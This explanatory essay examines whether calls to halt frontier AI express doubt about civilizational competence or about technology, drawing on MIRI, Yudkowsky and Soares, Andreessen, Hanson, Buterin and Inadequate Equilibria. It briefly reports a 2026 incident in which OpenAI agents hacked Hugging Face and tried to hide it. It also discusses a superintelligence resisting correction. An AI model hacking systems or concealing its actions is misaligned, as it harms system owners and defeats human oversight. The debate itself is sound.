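# Do calls to halt frontier AI express doubt about civilization or doubt about technology?

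## Who wants frontier AI halted, and the charge that they fear technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these systems on huge amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its answers score well. Engineers choose the procedure and the scoring, but they do not set the numbers themselves and can explain only part of what the numbers do.

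Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Most of the difficulty comes from that last condition. People can check a weaker system's work and retrain it when it goes wrong. With a stronger system, they may not notice the fault, or the system may be able to stop them from fixing it.

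Some researchers and campaigners think the danger is grave enough that frontier AI development should stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, are among the best known. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with today's methods would have aims that nobody chose, and that humanity would almost certainly not survive. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares sees a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than a decade left. He also said of this outcome, "I don't think it's inevitable."

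MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives a longer version of the case. It starts from the claim that there is no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. At the board game Go, AI went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI's staff then argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal. Even without malice, a system indifferent to people could use up what they need to live. MIRI's staff conclude that governments can avert the catastrophe if they respond aggressively enough.

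### What a halt would involve

Yudkowsky called for a halt in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky thought a short pause was better than none, but he did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. The cap would fall over time because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the allied states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Some readers took this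 as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days after publication, Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant that and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

MIRI made the same demand its official aim. The first objective in its January 2024 strategy update is an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until human understanding of such systems has "drastically changed" and their owners can keep them out of malicious or careless hands. Failing that, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop the field later if they decide they must. That May, its *Communications Strategy* restated the goal as convincing major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" (MIRI, 2024).

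A halt here means a stop to the development of more capable general AI, with no fixed end date, usually meant to be worldwide and enforced. Its advocates differ on how much of today's AI it would affect. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November 2026 for an indefinite pause on only the biggest training runs. Under this version, companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and narrow systems such as DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, would be exempt.

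A slowdown is a smaller demand than a halt. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that several AI executives endorsed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, while other technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen helped write a plan that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that delay "gives society more time to prepare". People who want a halt often agree, but they doubt that anyone can decide in advance how much time to allow.

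Yudkowsky founded MIRI with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. He then examined this assumption, decided it was completely wrong, and by about 2003 had turned the institute toward alignment. From 2013 its researchers worked on the mathematical foundations of alignment, and from 2017 on a more engineering-heavy programme. At the end of 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI moved its main effort to policy and public communication. It explained in its strategy update that it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public had reacted to its warnings better than expected. By the end of 2024 MIRI was saying that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

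This history makes a lifelong aversion to AI an unlikely motive. It does not rule out a later loss of faith, since people who once had great hopes for a technology can turn against it.

### The charge

The suspicion that halt advocates simply fear technology varies in strength. A mild version appears in eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide to the debate's "warring camps". "Doomers" is the usual nickname for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. One picture caption reads, "Fear of technology's dangerous consequences for society goes back far in history," so readers can take the doomers as the latest example of an old fear.

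Daniel Greenfield (2026) is harsher in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, calling the movement's rhetoric "rife with alarmism and short on facts" and warning of an instant moral panic. He mocked Senator Bernie Sanders, who had organised an AI safety event at the US Capitol, for having said nothing about technology before then except that his phone had no apps. Greenfield grants that there are good reasons for concern about AI, but he objects to the people raising the alarm. His joke about the apps works only if ignorance or dislike of technology partly motivates them.

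Another comparison is with the nuclear freeze movement, the 1980s campaign to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from adding to their nuclear arsenals. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, revived the columnist Charles Krauthammer's verdict on the freeze, "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". That verdict accuses the movement of naivety about rival powers, a charge that would apply just as well to an advocate who loved technology.

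The full charge is technological pessimism, the belief that new technology cannot deliver what people hope for, or does more harm than good overall. Whether the charge is true affects how seriously to take the warnings about AI. Someone who distrusts all large new technologies would have warned about AI whatever the facts were, so their warning is weak evidence of danger. A warning from someone who welcomes most technologies is presumably based on something specific to AI, which they can be asked to explain.

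Many opponents of a halt don't question its advocates' motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that AI might not be so dangerous, according to Alexander (2026), who disputes his arguments in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, spoke on the same panel as Hendrycks and objected that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", Constantin reported. Either objection could be right regardless of how the advocates feel about technology.

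### The competence reading

One reply to the charge, the competence reading, is that calls for a halt come from doubt that civilization can solve alignment in time, not from lost faith in technology. The doubt is about civilizational competence, which is how well a society's science, companies and governments find and carry out solutions to problems it could in principle solve.

Yudkowsky's article in TIME gives a good deal of support to the reading that calls for a halt express doubt about civilization. He wrote that people could "in principle" survive creating something much smarter than themselves, and that makers could in principle give an AI a concern for human life. In much of the rest, he criticized how people are going about building it. After quoting a boast by Microsoft's chief executive about making Google dance, he commented, "This is not how the CEO of Microsoft talks in a sane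 world." He thought the field would have to close the next day if anyone held it to the engineering standards for an ordinary road bridge. He also described researchers who expect a catastrophe and keep working because they believe others would carry on without them.

A year earlier, in a post dated April Fool's Day 2022, Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) treats the post as only ostensibly a joke. If Yudkowsky had thought the problem insoluble, he would have had no reason to add the part about trying. In a footnote to the strategy update, MIRI wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of technology.

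Parts of the same update fit the competence reading less neatly. MIRI thought the situation dire primarily because technical understanding of alignment falls vastly short of what the task is likely to require, which is partly a claim about how hard the task is. According to another footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. If they are right, even well-run institutions would fail as long as present-day humans staffed them. This fits the competence reading only if the limits of human minds count as limits of civilization.

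Set out as an argument, the reading goes like this:

1. Alignment can be solved in principle.
2. The solution must work on the first critical try, meaning the first use of an AI powerful enough that a failure of alignment could not be corrected afterwards.
3. Science, companies and governments are not good enough to manage that in time.
4. A halt demands less of them than alignment does.
5. So frontier AI development should be halted.

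Each premise is open to dispute, and the sections that follow test them against what advocates have written and what has happened since.

Premise 1 separates the argument from technological pessimism. Without it, the natural conclusion would be a permanent ban. But advocates mostly assert it. Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence, so the claim that it can be done rests on there being no known reason why it can't.

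Premise 2 explains why ordinary competence might not be enough. Engineers made flying safe largely by studying crashes, but Yudkowsky argued in TIME that nobody would be left to study a failure of superintelligence. He guessed that making superintelligence safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could easily take at least thirty years, half the time the field had taken to reach the AI of 2023. One objection is that smaller failures will come first and teach people what they need to know, and some have already happened. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and in many cases tried to hide it. Gioino reported that the incident gave Soares hope, because the public could now see parts of his case borne out, apparently without lasting harm. The premise holds only if lessons from AI that people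 can still correct do not carry over reliably to AI that they cannot correct.

The reading depends mainly on premise 3, and the evidence for that premise can support opposing conclusions. A reader replying to MIRI's strategy update estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them from similar intellectual backgrounds. The reader considered this weak evidence that the problem would stay unsolved, since conceptual breakthroughs in physics had come suddenly after long confusion. That is a fair objection to inferring from slow progress that humans cannot solve alignment. But if premise 3 is true, we would also expect a civilization to put so few people, perhaps twenty, on a problem it has been told could kill everyone.

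Hendrycks's experience with regulation led him to something close to premise 3. According to Constantin, he told the panel that he had once preferred targeted technical regulation. After years of obstruction by the companies, he had come to think that "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. This is a judgement about companies and lawmakers, and someone could share it without thinking extinction nearly certain.

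Premise 4 looks the most awkward, because the governments that would have to enforce a halt belong to the civilization rated poorly in premise 3. Advocates answer that stopping requires no new science. *Today might be my last birthday*, by a halt advocate, points out that few suppliers control the materials of AI, so the United States and China could together cut off the supply. Its writer once thought governments "could not be sufficiently sane" to intervene, but has since changed position. Yudkowsky was gloomier, writing in a note added to the TIME article that he did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal. MIRI likewise judged that its policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to do so. Premise 4 is therefore a comparison, and it can be true even if a halt is improbable.

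The conclusion also requires a judgement missing from the list, that the danger outweighs what the world would lose by waiting. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as settled because they expect the alternative to be extinction. Someone who shares Pinker's view of the danger could doubt that judgement, and so accept all four premises but still reject a halt.

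## Whether advocates of a halt have lost faith in technology

It is hard to test the charge of technological pessimism while "faith in technology" stays vague. People use the phrase for at least three beliefs, and someone can hold one without the others:

- Faith in research is the belief that hard problems give way when capable people work on them for long enough.
- Faith in benefit is the belief that inventions do more good than harm on balance.
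- The presumption of permission is the belief that new inventions should go ahead unless someone gives a strong reason to stop them.

Asked about climate change in 2019, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos said that "you can invent your way out of any box", a remark the philosopher John Danaher uses as his opening example in *Techno-Optimism*. This is about as strong as faith in research gets. Losing that faith would mean deciding that important problems have no solution, or none that research could ever reach. A person can keep it while doubting that a particular group will solve a particular problem by a particular date, as engineers do when they turn down an impossible deadline.

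Some people who warn about AI have lost faith that research can make superintelligence controllable. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that controlling it is demonstrably impossible. Control would require people to explain and predict an AI's choices, and to check those explanations and predictions. Yampolskiy thinks nobody could predict a superintelligence's individual steps, even knowing its goals. Control may not require such detailed predictions, since a weak chess player who can't predict a strong program's moves can still safely predict that it will win. If Yampolskiy is right, premise 1 of the competence reading is false, and better institutions would not help.

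Losing faith in technology's benefits would mean concluding that it has done more harm than good, or will. Philosophers disagree about how much optimism this faith requires. Danaher defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key part in making good prevail over bad. Königs, in a reply to Danaher, thinks it is enough to believe that technology makes the world better. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone can hardly be an optimist about the coming decades in Danaher's sense, but could be one in Königs's sense about every technology except AI. Oxford University Press's textbook *A Critical Attitude to Technology* uses a similarly loose definition, describing a technological optimist who admits that some technologies have done no good but still thinks modern technology as a whole has brought enormous benefits.

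Someone who wants every invention to wait until its makers have shown it to be safe has given up the presumption of permission. This is a strong form of the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce something new. But a person can make an exception and still hold the presumption, since few of its defenders would allow the free sale of nerve gas.

### Nuclear power, cryonics and coal

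On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no to the question "Are you anti-technology?" They write that they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics, human intelligence augmentation and human challenge trials.

Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Nobody has yet been revived, so recommending it means betting heavily on future research. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out sooner whether a vaccine or drug works. Safety fears have held back both challenge trials and nuclear power, and supporting them despite those fears fits the presumption of permission. Augmentation, which Yudkowsky and Soares also regard as a possible way out of a halt, would change human beings themselves, which critics of technology often oppose.

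The hardest case Yudkowsky and Soares consider is the large amount of coal London burned while Britain industrialised. The smoke gave many people lung cancer, including people who had never agreed to the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would still applaud burning the coal, because industry raised living standards across the board. Many people with an ordinary faith in technology's benefits would hesitate to go that far.

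Advocates of a halt wrote the page to answer the charge that they hate technology, and anyone accused of that would list technologies they like. I would give little weight to a list of vaccines and solar panels.

But Yudkowsky and Soares expect several of these positions to be unpopular with their own readers, and praising coal smoke is unlikely to win those readers over. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky also recalls his early years of trying to hasten AI. He and Soares still want gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI to move faster.

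Advocates of a halt believe that research can solve even alignment if researchers get enough time. They describe the alternative to rushing as "taking the time to do the job properly", and Yudkowsky has imagined a textbook from the future full of simple methods that work. Frontier AI is the one project for which they drop the presumption that developers may proceed. They describe this exception more strongly themselves, asking why they lose trust in "the human spirit" and in science only when it comes to AI.

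### The scope argument

Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI as an exception because of "scope". They distinguish gambling with your own life from gambling with your customers' lives, and both from gambling with the lives of bystanders or the whole human species. AI is an exception because developing it means gambling with everyone's life, not only with the lives of those who consent. They add only afterwards that the objection holds "doubly so" when the field is woefully immature and the odds are awful.

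If the competence reading were right, we would expect the opposite order, with the weak science first. The scope argument is about the ethics of taking risks and applies to a wise civilization as much as to a foolish one. So the first reason they give is not a low opinion of civilization or of technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares probably don't think scope alone justifies a halt. If a highly competent society's scientists understood AI as well as engineers understand bridges, and put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at one in a million, building it would still risk every life, but Yudkowsky and Soares would probably let that society go ahead. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the same website, they approve of "justified risks" and reject any demand for mathematical proof of safety, which they think is probably impossible and would probably not be worth the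 effort. They object to AI because they think it is heading for disaster, not because its safeguards are imperfect.

Let *p* be the probability that building superintelligence kills everyone, and *p\** the highest probability worth accepting for the benefits. A halt makes sense when *p* is greater than *p\**. The scope argument supports setting *p\** very low because the possible loss is so large. Civilizational competence affects *p*, because better science and more careful companies would make failure less likely.

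The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses where to set *p\**. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, but he doesn't treat that figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed way to make decisions. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his own limit at 2%, because advanced AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because with a 2% risk per release, the chance of surviving falls below half after 35 releases. Aaronson's limit would easily allow the imaginary society's one-in-a-million risk, but not the actual risk, which Häggström judges to be well into double digits.

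Häggström also describes a real gamble with everyone's life. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question and found it very unlikely, though their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". If risking everyone's life is enough to make a gamble wrong, then going ahead with the test was wrong whatever the calculation showed. If the odds matter too, the answer depends on how far the physicists could trust their theory. They at least had a theory to calculate from, whereas nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for the aims of a superintelligence.

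Resting the scope argument on consent does not make it absolute, because a workable form of consent still depends on the quality of institutions. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that nobody has asked the sick, or their families, whether they want to take this gamble in the hope of a cure. But requiring everyone's agreement would give each person a veto, and Häggström points out that technological progress would then stop. Such a rule would also have forbidden the burning of coal in London, which Yudkowsky and Soares applaud. Häggström prefers democratic consent from voters who understand the risk, which a competent society could obtain.

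Nor would Yudkowsky and Soares halt a technology just because it is immature. They would let the inventor of a "mad" device risk the lives of volunteers who understood the dangers, however crude the science. Every technology was immature once, which may be why they start with scope when explaining what makes AI different. Elsewhere they say much more about the state of the field. *Resources for Chapter 11*, also on the book's website, accompanies a chapter about how AI companies approach alignment, titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science". The April Fool's Day post that Kraus quotes is about competence from the start.

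Nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone, so frontier AI requires a far higher standard of competence than other technologies did. Someone could admire modern science and still think it falls short of that standard. The doubt about civilization may therefore be milder than the competence reading implies, though Yudkowsky's own version is harsh.

Treating AI as an exception may still seem like special pleading, since opponents of any invention can call it a unique case. A fair check is to state the exception as a general rule and see what else it covers. A rule against risking human extinction on immature science would have applied to the 1945 atomic bomb test if the physicists had lacked a trustworthy theory. It would allow nuclear power stations, because their accidents do not threaten everyone. The rule is therefore not specific to AI, and its supporters accept what it permits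 as well as what it forbids.

### Andreessen, Hanson and Buterin

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, holds all three beliefs in a strong form. He writes that more technology can solve any material problem, and he counts the precautionary principle among his enemies because it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He lists "existential risk", the usual term for threats to humanity's survival, among the names for a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. He thinks the people captured by this campaign are resentful and bitter. If people die because someone blocked the AI that could have saved them, he calls their deaths "a form of murder".

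Andreessen's diagnosis fits Yudkowsky and Soares badly. They share his enthusiasm for nuclear power, and he calls the campaign against it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. His argument that delaying AI would lead to deaths is better. Roughly 60 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the people now alive. On the generous assumption that superintelligence would end all death on arrival, a year's delay would lead to that many deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a thousand should side with Andreessen, because a delay could lower that risk by at most 0.1 percentage points.

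Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a rogue superintelligence would kill the sick and dying people it was supposed to save. They recommend ordinary biomedical research, helped by narrow AI, and brain preservation for those who cannot wait. Most readers will find it hard to take brain preservation seriously as a substitute for a cure. The rest of the reply holds if the odds are anywhere near as bad as they believe. Andreessen's examples, such as vaccines and electric light, are good evidence that technology in general helps people, but they do little to show that the odds are better, because they are poor evidence about the aims of a machine more capable than its makers.

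Andreessen also distrusts many institutions, describing once-vital ones as "compromised and corroded and collapsing" and accusing them of blocking progress. He trusts markets instead, where a seller who disappoints buyers must learn or leave. So doubt about civilization leads to support for a halt only if one also doubts that markets would do better. Halt advocates have a reason to doubt this with frontier AI, because buyers can stop buying a bad product only if they survive it.

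Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks fear of AI is mostly fear of the future. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that hesitation over nuclear energy, genetic engineering and new financial assets left the world worse off, and that computing advanced furthest because people feared it least. He thinks the case for doom rests on the mere possibility that an AI could suddenly become both far more able and murderous. He suspects that recent advances have triggered an instinctive fear of powerful strangers. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes part of the fear to prejudice against metal minds and part to "simply fear of change".

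Hanson wants people to see AIs as descendants. He argues that most of what humans pass on is now culture, and that AIs will inherit it, including laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He compares keeping AI from developing to keeping everyone on Earth for fear that people in space will one day outnumber those who stayed. He says future humans will also have values that would shock people today, and asks why anyone should fear AIs more.

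The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the steps of this criticism in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*. People fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, or to have values that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both claims and concludes that the extra fear is unjustified. In this form, the argument depends on a factual denial that Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. They expect today's methods to produce drives "that relate only tangentially" to what the makers intended. Hostility to strange minds is also an unlikely motive for them, since they would consider it a tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.

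Hanson wrote in 2023 that people monitor and test AI agents so closely that an attempt to kill everyone would be a sudden, radical change. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was far less serious than such an attempt, but it weakens the claim that close monitoring keeps agents' behaviour satisfactory. Hanson's psychological explanation may still account for much of the public support for a halt, since people can back a proposal out of unease about change even when the people who proposed it have other reasons.

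Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) quotes its main passages in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*. Buterin is "very uneasy" about arguments for slowing technology and thinks even a decade of delay would do enormous harm. But he makes an exception for AI, which he regards as a new type of mind that could overtake humans and might cause their extinction.

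Buterin's example is evidence against equating alarm about AI with technological pessimism. It is also a problem for halt advocates, because he treats AI as an exception much as they do but proposes something other than a halt. He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves, and to avoid rescue plans that give a small group extreme and opaque power. He was still arguing about how far anyone can steer AI in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate with Extropic founder Guillaume Verdon. A person can accept that AI is different and still think a halt is the wrong remedy, for reasons that have more to do with political power than with technology.

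Nielsen shares Buterin's unease about slowing technology, but he adds that progress sometimes means giving up a technology. His examples include asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He thinks humans are "actually quite good" at this, even when the industries are enormously profitable. If he is right, there is more hope for a halt, but less reason to justify one by saying that civilization is incompetent. However, the harm from asbestos and CFCs built up over decades, so scientists had time to measure it and governments could still act after getting it wrong.

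## Civilizational inadequacy as Yudkowsky defined it

A society that succeeded in giving up CFCs may still handle other tasks badly. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book published in November 2017, Yudkowsky tried to explain which tasks a society will handle badly and why. He uses "civilizational inadequacy" to mean a society's failure to make achievable improvements because of how its incentives and institutions fit together. The competence reading relies heavily on this idea, but Yudkowsky wrote the book while MIRI was still trying to solve alignment itself, and he did not use it to call for a halt.

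### Efficient, exploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky wanted a way to tell whether an improvement that looks obvious, but that nobody has made, would actually work. The problem resembles an old joke in which two economists come across a $20 bill on the street, and one explains that it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already. That reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but a bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York for hours probably is a fake.

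He starts with efficient markets. A market is efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict how its prices will move on average. The market for shares in large American companies is close to efficient for nearly everyone, because thousands of skilled people search for mispriced shares, and anyone who finds one can profit by trading it, which corrects the price.

Prices in a market can be wrong without offering anyone an easy profit. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who believe prices can only rise, and 10,000 investors who expect a crash. The investors can refuse to buy, but they have no way to bet against a particular house. The optimists bid against each other until half of them give up, and prices stay too high even though many people know they are. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, because people who see the error cannot gain by correcting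 it. In an exploitable market, somebody has usually corrected the error already because doing so is profitable.

Adequacy extends the idea beyond money. In Yudkowsky's example, part of a society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people have already taken all the obvious opportunities to save lives that cheaply, and inadequate if any remain. Judging adequacy therefore requires specifying both an input and an output. For example, a university system can be very good at turning money into prestige but bad at turning it into health.

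In a simple model of how this might happen, academics take on any project that earns them at least two citations per day of work, and funders back any project that brings them enough prestige per dollar. Nobody takes on or funds a project that would save many lives but bring few citations and little prestige. If the academics alone had the wrong goals, a single altruistic academic could fix the problem, because funders would be eager to pay for the project. But when both groups have the wrong goals, the altruist can't get funding.

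Everyone in the model competes hard for citations and prestige, and being better at saving lives gives a newcomer no advantage in that competition. A person can know better than an institution without being able to replace it. Yudkowsky hung about 130 bright bulbs around his home after a standard light box failed to relieve his wife's winter depression, and her symptoms mostly went away. He had found no published study of the idea, but he didn't expect to get rich from it or to change medical practice. One patient over two winters is weak evidence for a treatment, and he wrote that he would be moderately surprised if this one worked reliably.

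### Three causes of failure

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of lasting failure into three groups. In the first, the people making a decision gain nothing by getting it right. In the second, they cannot tell whom to believe. In the third, everyone is stuck in an arrangement that no one can leave by acting alone.

The Bank of Japan is his main example of decision-makers who do not benefit from making good decisions. For years its critics, including Nobel laureates, said that it was creating too little money and holding back the economy. Yudkowsky agreed with them after reading economics blogs, and a friend asked how he could claim to know this. He answered that nobody had both the power to fix the mistake and a reason to. The bank's governors got no bonus when the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake could not overrule the governors, and they could not profit from it because share prices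 already reflected the bad policy.

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander invented payoffs to show how this might look to a central banker. Keeping money tight is the respectable policy, so the banker gains 10 points if the economy booms and loses none if it collapses. A banker who loosens also gains 10 points in a boom but loses 10 in a collapse, because everyone will blame the banker for trying it.

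Let *q* be the chance of a boom under tight money and *p* the chance under loose money. Tight money is worth 10*q* to the banker, and loose money 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. The banker gains by loosening only if *p* is greater than 0.5 + *q*/2. If the chance of a boom is 20% under tight money, it must be more than 60% under loose money for the banker to gain. If it is 50%, loosening would more than double the chance of a boom, but a self-interested banker would still keep money tight.

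In 2013 a new governor of the Bank of Japan, under pressure from a new prime minister, set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reports that the economy, which had been shrinking, then grew by 2.3%. Growth can pick up for many reasons, so this is weaker evidence for the policy than it may seem. One early reader also objected that Japan had not been doing so badly. Between 1992 and 2007 its output per working-age adult grew by 1.4% a year, compared with 2.0% in the United States. The case makes it plausible that experts can persist in a mistake that outsiders can see, but the size of this mistake is disputable.

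The book's longest example is about babies who cannot digest food and must be fed through a vein. Short bowel syndrome, the condition it mentions most often, affects about 1,000 American babies a year. From 1961 the fat in their feed came from soybean oil, and about 30% of the babies on it died by age four. In one trial, 4 of 42 babies given fish oil after developing liver damage died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one hospital in the United States could supply a suitable feed, and selling it across state lines was illegal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the fish-oil product, Omegaven, in 2018, the year after the book came out.

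Several people could have acted sooner, but each had a reason not to. A doctor who used an unapproved feed risked dismissal, and a hospital that allowed it risked a lawsuit. Only small studies existed, and scientists had little to gain from running the large one that would have settled the matter, because journals and hiring committees reward discoveries more than confirmations.

The parents had every reason to act, but most of them didn't know, and those who did had trouble convincing anyone else. Yudkowsky compares them to an honest person selling a used car. Buyers can't tell honest sellers from dishonest ones, so they discount what both say. People likewise hear so many alarms that they discount true ones. Alexander guessed that out of perhaps ten thousand affected parents, about a hundred would both look into the question and separate the real warning from the false ones, which is too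 few to move a government agency.

A reader commenting on Aaronson's *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky* instead put most of the blame on the manufacturer's decision not to seek American approval. That also fits the theory, since the company would have paid for the approval process while the babies would have got most of the benefit. But it is a different explanation, and the fact that both fit the theory so easily is a reason for caution.

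The remaining cause is easiest to see in a small game. Craigslist is a classified ads website where, according to Yudkowsky, buyers and sellers cannot rate each other. He imagines a better site called Danslist. The payoffs below are invented, with the sellers' first and the buyers' second.

| | Buyers use Craigslist | Buyers use Danslist |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers use Craigslist | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Sellers use Danslist | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

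If everyone is on Craigslist, a seller or buyer who moves alone drops from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone being on Danslist is another Nash equilibrium, and everyone would prefer it. A seller who thinks the buyers will move with probability *p* should move only if 3*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 40%. So people can stay on the worse site for years, even though they all want to leave, because each expects the others to stay.

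Scientific publishing has a similar problem. Scientists send their best work to prestigious journals because hiring committees look there, and the committees look there because those journals get the best work. Publishers such as Elsevier could therefore raise their prices without losing many authors. A joint move can solve the problem, and in a few cases a whole editorial board has resigned together and started a new journal.

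Once everyone has moved to Danslist, nobody wants to go back, so the agreement needs no policing. The prisoner's dilemma is harder because each player does better by breaking the bargain whatever the other does, even though both would gain if both kept it. Yudkowsky isn't surprised when people fail to cooperate in that situation without enforcement. He finds it more frustrating when people can't reach a better arrangement that would last without it.

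### Stupidity, malice and ignorance

None of these causes requires anyone to be stupid. Yudkowsky thinks systems usually end up "dumber than the people in them". He recalls being surprised when someone thought he blamed slow scientific progress on unimpressive scientists. That person supposed that sending people from Yudkowsky's circle into biotechnology would produce breakthroughs.

Aaronson admired the book but thought it gave too little weight to plain obstinacy. He wrote that in about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he eventually reached a single official who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. A reader of the Slate Star Codex review replied that if a lazy or stupid person can break a system, sooner or later one will, so we may as well blame the system. The reply is partly persuasive, because stupidity explains a mistake better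 than it explains why nobody corrects it. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, since any foolish act can then count as a flaw in the system. Whether the fault lies with the official or the system matters in practice, because replacing one official is much easier than getting everyone to change at once.

*Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, deals with malice and indifference as explanations. Yudkowsky questions the idea that the babies died because their parents didn't care very much, pointing out that some parents drove for hours every month to collect the fish-oil feed from Boston. He thinks cynical explanations need checking like any others, and that sloppy ones are usually wrong.

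Inadequacy also differs from ignorance. A society is inadequate only if it neglects something its members know how to do or could discover with an obvious experiment. A medieval town that lost half its people to plague for want of antibiotics was ignorant rather than inadequate, because no cure was within its reach. By this test, the lack of a solution to alignment doesn't show inadequacy, because nobody has a solution to neglect. A halt advocate would have to show that the field is neglecting work that could lead to one.

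Any civilization also looks inadequate beside one whose members are all far more intelligent. Yudkowsky mostly avoids this problem by focusing on cases where many people inside the system want a better result but something about the system blocks them. The Japanese and medical cases meet that condition, but his later belief that humans should become smarter before attempting alignment does not, so the theory doesn't support it.

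### From the theory to a halt

The book is mainly about when a person or a small group can do better than established experts. In a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute carried in November 2017, MIRI described the book's subject as "civilizational dysfunction and outperformance".

Yudkowsky applied this to his own institute. When people in Europe asked why MIRI expected to do better than academia, he answered that it was funded by individual donations and so could ignore the pressure to publish. Its staff could spend years on risky problems if they accepted that they would not be competitive in the best journals. He also recalled that before 2015 many people were working to make AI more capable but almost nobody was working on alignment. If academics had neglected alignment because it did little for their careers, a small group might make progress that researchers in a crowded field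 would already have made.

This suited MIRI's plan at the time, which was to work out how to build safe AI before anyone built dangerous AI. So in 2017 a low opinion of civilization was a reason to do the research oneself.

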